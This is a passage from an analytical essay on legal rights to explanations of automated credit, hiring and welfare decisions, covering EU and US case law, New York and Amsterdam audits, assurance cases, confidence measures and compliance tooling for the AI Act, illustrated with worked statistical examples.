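The CJEU answered that the score is itself a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA reached the score.

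Whether a score is a decision therefore depends largely on a frequency:

Pr[refusal, given a score below the required level].

The CJEU did not say how close to 1 this has to be. The banks hold the records that would show the actual figure, so lower courts have had to infer it. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Bamberg Regional Court relied in March 2025 on letters from banks and on the fact that companies pay for the score. The OQ ruling concerned two separate companies, but a lender whose own officers follow its network in almost every case would be unwise to assume that their signatures take its decisions outside Article 22.

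Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on 21 October 2026 on who has to prove that a score was decisive. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it rated them, who had received their scores and exactly how it calculated the scores, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). An appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the factors. The BGH overturned that order and sent the cases back because the Dresden judges had not established whether the scores had harmed anyone.

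Claimants have to prove this harm, but the BGH made that much easier. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), they need only show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that a decision against them followed soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. This seems fair, since a refused customer has no access to the bank's records. The presumption does not help someone who merely wants to know how SCHUFA rates her, but a German law due to take effect on 20 November 2026 will require SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not a score has done harm. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also ties the right to an explanation to an automated decision with significant effects.

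### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives the fullest account of what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and relied on trade secrecy to withhold the rest. However, the information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

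An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act, although Dun & Bradstreet had supplied nothing more. CK challenged that refusal in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the data used, the formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also said CK should receive a list of the scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

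That list would suit a scorecard, because CK could look up her points on each factor, add them and compare the total with her score. The other scores would show whether the company applied the same rule to everyone. Neural networks have no such table, so the expert's standard would have been very demanding for a lender that uses them.

The CJEU instead held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

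Any lender can produce a counterfactual by querying its network, so this standard requires no new mathematics. But telling our applicant that an extra $5,000 of income would have got her the loan would not reveal that her file contains the debt of someone with the same name. To find that error, she needs a copy of her data, which the GDPR separately entitles her to. Even with the counterfactual and her data, she could not tell whether the network scores people like her too low.

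The CJEU rejected Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. A company that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. A judge or official can therefore check an explanation that the customer cannot check herself, if they have the expertise.

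German courts have since disagreed about the details. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) requires an explanation of which data affect a score, how they affect it and with what weight, and holds that trade secrecy does not prevent this. Another German court had accepted trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the weights. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA had to give a customer an individual explanation of how it arrived at a score of 85.96%, as PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. A lender had refused this customer too, although a layperson might well think 86% was a good score.

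The BGH has also made clear that if the Dresden court finds that the four claimants have a right to an explanation, SCHUFA's 2023 letters did not provide it. The letters contained tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, and referred readers to SCHUFA's website for more, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*.

### Checking a model that nobody may see

The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from a statistical model called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and decide whom to dismiss. The model estimates how much a teacher has added to pupils' test results, taking the pupils' earlier results into account. The teachers' union sued and asked for a way to verify the scores. SAS Institute, which calculated them, treated its software as a trade secret. An expert for the union got limited access during the lawsuit but could not reproduce the scores. The district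 conceded that it could not quickly correct an error in one teacher's score, because that would require a new analysis that might change everyone else's.

In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the calculation, and so might lose their jobs through an error nobody could find. He rejected their separate claim that the model was too inaccurate for a rational government to use, because the US Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. SAS did not have to reveal its software. The judge thought that if secrecy prevents a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop using the secret method for such decisions. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

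A court in The Hague applied a similar standard in 2020 to SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers asked the court to stop it. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people that the system had flagged them. The judges could not establish how sophisticated the technology was. They held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

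Courts sometimes allow the use of a system whose workings are secret. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, who had objected that the judge saw a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program whose weights he could not examine. The court noted that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. Checking the inputs is a weak safeguard, since the formula may be badly designed even if they are correct.

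The judges in these cases mostly asked whether the affected person, or someone acting for her, could understand and check the decision. None of the courts required a mathematical account of why the model worked. The Houston case counts somewhat against Pinch's diagnosis, because statisticians had published the theory behind EVAAS in outline, but the teachers still could not contest the decisions without the data and the program.

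### Justification or explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the law should require a justification of the decision and that a technical explanation of the model is not enough. He relies on a philosophical distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons she gives for it. We expect a judge, for example, to state the facts and the law and to show how her conclusion follows, but not to report her brain activity or passing thoughts during the hearing.

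Górski argues that attributions and weights describe how the system arrived at its output, which helps developers find bugs, but that most applicants cannot use them to contest a refusal. He therefore thinks a bank should explain how the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions led to the refusal. It should not simply cite the score, just as a Polish court that relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert has decided. He adds that in consumer credit, the right to an explanation in the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive displaces Article 86 of the AI Act. That right applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, so an applicant would not have to prove that the score was decisive.

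In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for not explaining to an applicant why its system had rejected his credit card application. The man had a good credit score and a high, regular income. The bank described its scoring in general terms but would not say why it considered him a poor risk.

However, a justification written after a decision may have nothing to do with what the system acted on. An appeal court can deal with a judge's hidden motives by examining her stated reasons and deciding the case again, but an applicant refused by an AI system often has nobody to review the decision this way. In CK's case, the account she received did not match the assessment that led to her being refused the contract. Language models can also write fluent reasons that leave out what changed their answer. Górski accepts that they could produce convincing but false justifications,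 and suggests adding logical rules that express experts' knowledge of how the system works. Those rules would have to describe the system correctly, so his solution still needs a reliable explanation of it.

One can test a justification without opening the network. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that it refused her because her debt payments exceed 40% of her income. An auditor can look up

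Pr[approval, given debt payments above 40% of income].

If the lender approved 30% of such applicants, the stated reason is at best incomplete. If it approved almost none, the reason could be genuine, although the network might have relied on something else that these applicants have in common.

Górski is right that an applicant who wants to object needs reasons she can dispute. But if she suspects discrimination, she needs to know what actually influenced the decision, and a respectable reason supplied later could hide that. The CJEU's words "actually applied" seem to require that an explanation be both intelligible and true. They leave open how a company should prove that an explanation much simpler than its model is true.

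### Modelling a challenge as an argument

In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), Prajescu and Confalonieri propose representing legal reasoning as arguments that can defeat one another. They think this suits the law better than other kinds of explanation, because a new fact or a stronger rule can overturn a legal conclusion. In the standard model, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, a user lists the arguments and states which attack which. A program accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

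Our applicant's dispute over the namesake's debt might look like this:

| Argument | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a: Refuse her, because she scored 0.74 | None | Rejected |
| b: The score includes a debt that is not hers | a | Accepted |
| c: The debtor has the same name as she does | b | Rejected |
| d: The debtor has a different date of birth | c | Accepted |

Without argument d, the program accepts c, rejects b and upholds the refusal. The result depends on whether she can see the debtor's date of birth. Let F be the lender's arguments, E the arguments that she can support with the information she has, and G the set that the program accepts. Her challenge succeeds in the model if

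a ∉ G(F ∪ E).

Before sending a refusal, a lender could use this condition to check, for each common kind of error, whether the letter and accompanying data would let an affected person make the argument that reverses the decision. The court records show that the information needed for that argument was often missing, but they contain no systematic way to find such gaps in advance. An appeals desk that stored its cases in this form could also count which arguments succeed and which fail for lack of evidence.

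The model does not settle conflicts of value. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, the program leaves both undecided. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe how to represent a precedent as a rule for each side and another rule stating which takes priority. Somebody still has to decide which takes priority, for instance between "refuse anyone below the cut-off" and "do not rely on a disputed debt".

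A larger problem is that a neural network does not compute its score by weighing arguments like these. The diagram describes the dispute about the decision, so, like any justification written afterwards, it may not show how the system reached that decision. Francesco Leofante and colleagues argued in 2024 for systems that use argumentation to revise their decisions when someone challenges them, which would make the arguments part of the decision procedure. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in judicial settings as an open challenge. Until such tests exist, the main support for the claim that argumentation is the best method for law is that it resembles how lawyers reason.

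### An audit law in numbers

New York City has tried to make operators produce evidence before anyone complains. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

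impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law does not set a minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and comply. The audit also does not test whether the tool selects people who are good at the job.

For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without a report is not necessarily breaking the law. It might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, since it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employers make that judgement themselves, and an outsider cannot tell a justified exemption from a violation. Some employers may also prefer not to publish an audit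 that could help someone sue them for discrimination.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforces the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, operators misdirected 75% of those about hiring tools. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because complaints could be misdirected and candidates who do not know that a tool screened them out have no reason to complain.

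The calculation this law requires is simple and takes little effort. It is harder to establish who has to do it and to check whether they did, and improving the mathematics of fairness would not solve either problem.

### A welfare model that the city stopped

Amsterdam went much further than most operators in testing a system before relying on it. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a detailed account in 2025. The city wanted to investigate fewer people wrongly while catching more real problems. It consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, tested for bias, and chose an additive model with 15 features that people can read. The model did not use nationality or sex as an input.

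The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Their fairness measure compared how often it wrongly flagged people from different groups. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants. The developers then gave some training cases more weight, which largely removed the difference in their tests.

In 2023 the city ran the model for three months on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, this time being more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems. The city ended the pilot that November.

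Chance may explain part of the reversal, because the numbers were small. If the model had wrongly flagged 60 of 800 women and 45 of 800 men, for example, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The new applicants may also have differed from the people in the training data, whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate because something looked suspicious. But chance does little to justify the model, since the city had to show that it was an improvement and the pilot gave no sign of that.

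The readable model and the reweighted data did not prevent the failure, although they probably made it easier to study. The live trial revealed it, because the city had decided beforehand what the model had to achieve and was willing to stop. Some members of the welfare recipients' council had objected to scoring applicants for possible fraud at all, and better results in the pilot would not have answered that objection.

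### How selected the cases are

These records are a poor guide to how often decision systems go wrong. CK disputed a small phone contract for years, including more than five between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's answer. The Houston teachers had a union, and organisations brought the case against SyRI. Few refused borrowers have that much persistence or support. Amsterdam is also unusual, because the city gave journalists access to a project that had failed.

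Some kinds of error also lead to lawsuits more often than others. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people because of errors in their files and another 1,000 because its network scores them too low. If one in 100 of the first group sues, but only one in 10,000 of the second, courts will see about ten cases of bad data and probably none of a bad network. A judge who knew only those cases would think that correcting files would prevent nearly all wrongful refusals.

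Discrimination is especially hard to detect from a single file. Prajescu and Confalonieri recall that the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. A family that received a repayment demand could not detect that pattern from its own letter, because it would have needed other families' records.

As far as the records show, a neural network was not central to any of the court cases. The judges dealt with secret weights, wrong data and calculations that nobody could repeat, all of which can occur with an ordinary scorecard. They did not have to decide whether a lender may give only approximately true reasons when nobody can extract better ones from its model.

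## Safety arguments, compliance checks and what practitioners report

A lender that must defend its system before a court or a supervisor might have a proof about one rule, an error rate from a sample, a trial with loan officers and a year of appeals records. Each covers part of what the supervisor wants to know and depends on its own assumptions. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. An assurance case for a safety claim is called a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context.

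### A small case for the lender

An assurance case starts from a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers a general wording, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle. The lender has to replace the vague words with its own. Its top claim might be that, for personal loans to adults over the next twelve months, the system

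- refuses at most 3% of the applicants who would repay,
- approves nobody whose instalment exceeds their recorded income, and
- reverses at least nine in ten refusals that result from a file error and that the applicant challenges.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody gets a loan with an instalment above their recorded income | A fixed rule after the network, whose code two programmers have reviewed | An officer may be able to bypass the rule |
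| 2. Last year the system refused at most 3% of those who would repay | The lender approved a random 200 of the people it would have refused, and 40 repaid | Staff may have chased these 200 borrowers harder for payment |
| 3. The appeals desk corrects at least nine in ten file errors that applicants challenge | Testers planted 100 errors and complained about them, and the desk corrected 96 | Real complaints may be less clear |
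| 4. Next year's applicants will behave like last year's | Monthly comparison of applications, and the credit committee's judgement | A large local employer may close |

For the second sub-claim, suppose that 10,000 people applied, that the network scored 1,000 below the cut-off, and that 8,640 of the other 9,000 repaid. If 20% of the 1,000 would have repaid, the system wrongly refuses 200 people, or 2.3% of all those who would repay. Sampling error could raise that to about 2.9%, which is still under the limit.

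Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. The most serious one here is the possible closure of a large employer, because it could make the top claim false even if everything the lender measured last year was correct. No further test on last year's borrowers can rule it out. A theorem can put an upper limit on the damage once someone states how much the population may change, but the credit committee has to judge how much it will change. The case should record who made that judgement and why, so that others can challenge it.

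The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Managing assurance deficits* lists four responses to a gap of this kind: change the design, restrict how people use the system, gather more information, or accept the risk. The lender could stop automatic refusals whenever local unemployment rises by two percentage points. It could also ask the employer about its plans. If the lender accepts the risk, the supervisor at least knows what that risk is.

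### Where AI assurance might go wrong

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's in London, and John Rushby, of the American research institute SRI International, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) identifies three ways for AI assurance to fail. Assurance may address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the right ones, or fail to communicate its claims to the public.

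Bloomfield and Rushby compare AI practice with eight steps that engineers follow for systems such as flight control. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do there, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the safety requirements, and assemble an assurance case. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace the accidents to failures in checking the safety requirements, and sometimes in earlier steps. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

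If that record is right, much research on neural networks addresses verification, the step that has caused aviation the least trouble. But verification works in aviation because engineers understand how their software operates, and nobody understands a trained network as well. AI developers therefore have trouble with verification as well as with requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby find only three of their eight steps in the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. They say the proposal leaves out hazard analysis, the check on requirements and the overall case, though it may include them implicitly.

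They say random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) deliver "very low confidence". That judgement applies a standard meant for systems that must almost never fail. For a lender that may wrongly refuse up to 3% of good applicants, a few hundred well-chosen cases are decent evidence. Their main remedy is a strongly assured guard, such as the lender's rule on instalments. But a guard works where checking an answer is easier than producing it, and no simple program can check whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The guard therefore supports the first sub-claim but not the second.

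Their approach, Assurance 2.0, also makes people ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what they already believed, and whether it fits the opposite claim equally well. One way to express this is the ratio

Pr[evidence, given that the claim is true] / Pr[evidence, given that the claim is false].

Suppose the lender claims that its officers review every refusal, and offers their signatures as evidence. Officers who never opened the files would have signed too, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the signatures give almost no support to the claim. A log showing that officers opened each file would be better evidence, though it would not show that they read it.

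Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance work. They want critics to write counter-cases, which argue for the opposite of the top claim. A consumer group could write one about the lender, using complaints that never reached the appeals desk.

### Burton's gap and the causes nobody has listed

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, analyse why the usual safety arguments fall short for self-driving vehicles and describe three kinds of uncertainty. Specification uncertainty means that nobody can fully state what safe behaviour is in every situation. Technical uncertainty means that components perform unpredictably, for instance when a neural network processes a camera image unlike any in its training data. Both contribute to assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the safety argument is complete and valid and will stay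 so.

Burton and McDermid call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the semantic gap. They trace it to the complexity of the environment and of the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human driver who hears "take care near the school" understands much that is left unsaid, all of which a carmaker has to write down.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of the environment and the system, so that engineers can state more rigorously whether safety requirements are complete and consistent. Suppose, for example, that it rains 10% of the time. In rain, a car's camera is unreliable 20% of the time and its braking distance is too long half the time. In dry weather, the figures are 1% and zero. An engineer who treats the two problems as unrelated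 multiplies their overall frequencies, 2.9% and 5%, and expects both at once about 0.15% of the time. The true figure is 1%, almost seven times higher, because rain causes both. A diagram with an arrow from rain to each problem shows the missing requirement.

But the diagram contains only causes that somebody thought of. Burton and colleagues claim only that their proposals together may help reduce the gaps. The earlier report says that some unknown conditions that trigger a failure will inevitably remain in complex systems. It adds that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, does not say how to set a limit on the number that can be tolerated. Burton and McDermid therefore want vehicles that can cope with unforeseen events and are monitored after launch, and they want managers and regulators to share the work.

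*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) restates the remaining uncertainty as a residual risk that has to be acceptable by society's standards. This makes clear that engineers alone cannot decide whether the risk is acceptable. It also makes the problem sound easier to solve than it is, because nobody can compare a risk from unidentified causes with a limit.

### Whether confidence can have a number

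An assurance case has to state how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. In the lender's case, "at most 3%" describes the system's safety, and "we are 95% sure of that" would describe the confidence in that figure.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) mentions two benefits that people hope for from such a number. It would give decision-makers something finer than a yes or no, and it would tell the people writing the case when they could stop. There is another argument for it. Suppose the lender is 95% sure that it wrongly refuses at most 3% of good applicants, and can say nothing about the rate if it is mistaken. In the worst case, the rate it should expect is

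0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 100% = 7.85%.

Cutting the claimed rate to 1% would lower this to 5.95%, while raising the confidence to 99% would lower it to 3.97%. A lender that reports only the claimed rate could spend its money on the less effective improvement.

The objection is that doubts accumulate. If uᵢ is the probability that step i of an argument is wrong, a cautious rule gives

confidence ≥ 1 − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ).

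*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven elements requires 99.3% confidence in each. With 50 elements at 98% each, the rule gives zero, which means that it no longer guarantees any confidence in the claim, not that the claim is false. Many of the inputs are also experts' subjective judgements, and an expert can hardly tell 98% from 99.3% confidence in a statement such as "the list of hazards is complete".

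Some engineers instead count the doubts, or defeaters, that they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a score of 9|10 means nine of ten defeaters have been resolved. The score is easy to inflate by listing trivial doubts, and it gives the closure of a large employer the same weight as a spelling mistake. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a way to update confidence while the system is in use. Subjective logic separates ignorance from disbelief, so a new system can start with "don't know" instead of an invented 50%.

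Numbers seem useful for individual sub-claims, where a sample supports them, and for finding the weakest step. A single figure for the whole case would mostly reflect how finely the argument is divided. Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly begin by making the argument logically sound and dealing with the defeaters, and treat probabilities as a supplement.

### Institutions in place of theory

The strongest argument for trusting AI decisions as doctors trust MRI scanners is that people who depend on a technology almost never understand it. They need good reason to think that competent people have checked it, will notice when it fails and have the power to stop it. Aircraft software supports this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby call the methods used to verify it "quite elementary", mainly code reviews, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and tests, with very little formal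 proof. These methods are slow and expensive, but they have an excellent record. On this view, a lender does not need Pinch's theorem about reversed training data if it has independent testers, compulsory incident reports and a supervisor who can switch the system off.

In SOTA Letters, Pinch says the scanner is backed by published science, professional validation, regulation and a social compact that encourages these communities to trust one another and to deserve that trust. Credit scoring already has some of this.

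| Support behind the scanner | Position for a lender's network |
|---|---|
| Published science | Good on prediction and sampling, thin on what training produces |
| Professionals who validate its use | Banks employ model validators, but accreditation criteria for outside auditors are unsettled |
| Regulation that sets limits of reliable use | Credit and data protection law apply, but the AI Act's high-risk duties and most of its standards are still to come |
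| A social compact | Weak, since refused applicants have had to sue to learn how companies scored them |

CISAC adds that assurance methods already work for some narrower uses of AI but are at an early stage for systems built on large language models. A credit network is a narrow use, so Pinch's reply applies less strongly to it than to a chatbot that gives financial advice.

Technicians also check a scanner by scanning a phantom, an object whose structure they know. They can then use physics to explain why a good image of the phantom means good images of patients. The lender has no applicants whose creditworthiness it knows in advance, and no comparable theory. Bloomfield and Rushby call for this kind of theory, one that leads "from something measured to something useful". Doctors can rely on institutions instead of learning the theory themselves, but the people who validate the scanner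 still use it. For a lender whose applicants change slowly, ordinary statistics may provide enough theory.

### Turning the AI Act into automatic checks

Software developers run automatic tests whenever they change a program, and release it only if it passes. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies this practice to the AI Act. It provides 43 pass-or-fail checks for systems that generate text, and each check stores a record under the article of the Act it concerns.

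| Subject (articles) | Checks | What they look at | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (10, 11, 53) | 7 | Whether records of sources and versions exist | Whether the data suit the purpose |
| Risk (9) | 8 | Whether changes trigger a new assessment | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Output (10, 13, 50) | 5 | Whether wording varies with the user's background | Whether users can interpret the output |
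| Oversight (14) | 7 | Whether staff approve, sample and log decisions, and have time to | Whether staff catch errors |
| Robustness (15) | 9 | Share of listed attacks that fail | Attacks not on the list |
| Logging (12) | 7 | Whether logs are complete and tamper-evident | Whether the logged decisions were right |

The robustness and output checks measure behaviour, but many of the others only confirm that a record, a rule or a procedure exists. For a base model from another company, the software checks that the supplier's summary of training data is present and machine-readable, which is reasonable because the Act requires only a summary from the supplier. For oversight, confirming that a procedure exists is seriously inadequate, since none of the seven checks measures how often reviewers correct a wrong answer. Paul and Nandy exclude quality management, the conformity assessment procedure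 and registration, and assume that a lawyer has already decided whether the system is high-risk.

Where the Act says "appropriate", they make the provider declare a number. The pass mark for robustness is

T = max(F, B − δ),

where B is the level the provider claimed in its documentation, δ the drop it tolerates and F a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, later, a standard. A provider that claimed 95%, with a tolerance of 3 points and a minimum of 85%, has to reach 92%. One that claimed only 88% has to reach 85%, so modest claims make the test easier. The gain is that the choice is visible and a supervisor can dispute it.

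The bias check has a similar weakness. It compares eight features of the system's wording, such as how strongly it recommends something, across requests that are identical except for the kind of person making them. The system passes if no difference is statistically significant. A provider that tests fewer requests is therefore more likely to pass, unless someone also sets the sample size.

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two systems. One was an advisory chatbot in the Act's creditworthiness category that handled 12,000 queries a day. Its operator rebuilt the document collection every week without a new assessment, and after three rebuilds the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. The software flagged the first rebuild because the files had changed. In all, it reproduced the eight findings of a manual expert audit in 18 hours of work instead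 of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing what it had flagged. This is good evidence that the software saves labour, but agreement with the manual audit cannot reveal problems that both missed. Paul and Nandy also concede that they identified the failures using their own reading of the Act.

The operator reviewed 50 answers a day, which the software flagged as far below the number needed to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. Whether 50 is far too few depends on what "detect" means here, which was not disclosed. If it means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 reviews are enough and 50 are almost enough. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, the operator may need about 385.

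Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose that software should also repair violations. An "Inspector" would diagnose the system and a "Mechanic" would change its data, code or weights, repeating the cycle until the Inspector found no violation. The proposal is a blueprint with design goals, not a working tool. The Inspector would need complete, current and verified information about the system, and Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying information from an untrusted supplier without direct access is an open problem.

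They rightly treat a false finding of compliance as the most serious error, but they equate avoiding it with high precision, the share of "compliant" verdicts that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 versions of a system break the law, and the Inspector passes all 950 lawful versions and 10 of the unlawful ones. Its precision is 99%, but it has missed a fifth of the violations. The repair loop adds another risk, because it keeps any change that passes the Inspector, even if the change does not fix the fault.

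### What practitioners report

People who build and audit AI systems say they lack usable tools. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme and a European industry association, says that general toolkits for bias and explanation often fail to meet the certification needs of high-stakes sectors. It also reports that evaluations take a lot of manual work, that systems often lack the specifications needed for verification, and that there are no clear mechanisms for approving assessment organisations. It draws on reviews of earlier projects and a workshop in April 2025, so it cannot show how many firms have these problems.

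Interview studies use more precise questions but have very few participants. *WeAudit* (2025) interviewed 10 industry practitioners about whether they could use bias reports written by ordinary users. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) asked four practitioners in e-commerce what they would need to know before acting on an audit finding. Such studies are good at finding common problems. If a fifth of practitioners have a problem, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of four has a 59% chance. They provide little evidence of how common the problem is, and researchers usually choose participants for their experience instead of at random.

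A survey reaches more people, but its results may not represent those who do not answer. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,720 people to assess 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits and received 143 responses, about 8%. Even if all 143 endorsed a requirement, support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. People who reply probably care more about audits than those who do not.

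Testimony from practitioners can establish that a tool has not reached the people who need it, but not that no such tool exists or could be built. An auditor may never have heard of a verifier that would answer her question in two minutes. Testimony is most persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when 46% of British financial firms told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used.

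Much of the other testimony serves the interests of the people who give it. In *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, published by the technology trade association techUK, the engineering consultancy Synoptix criticises standard checklists for ignoring what is particular to each model, data set and use. It also complains that risk-based methods do not show when an organisation has done enough, and recommends tailored, argument-based assurance like that used in aerospace and defence. The criticism of checklists is fair, and Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar one, but a consultancy earns more from a tailored argument than from a checklist. Developers who call the rules unclear may want lighter rules. Academics who find a gap can apply for a grant to fill it, and Pinch's letter openly lists grant applications among the results he hopes for.

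These interests don't make the claims false. A buyer could test some of the claims by giving several assurance firms the same system with ten planted faults, and comparing how many faults each firm finds, how many sound parts it wrongly criticises and what it charges.
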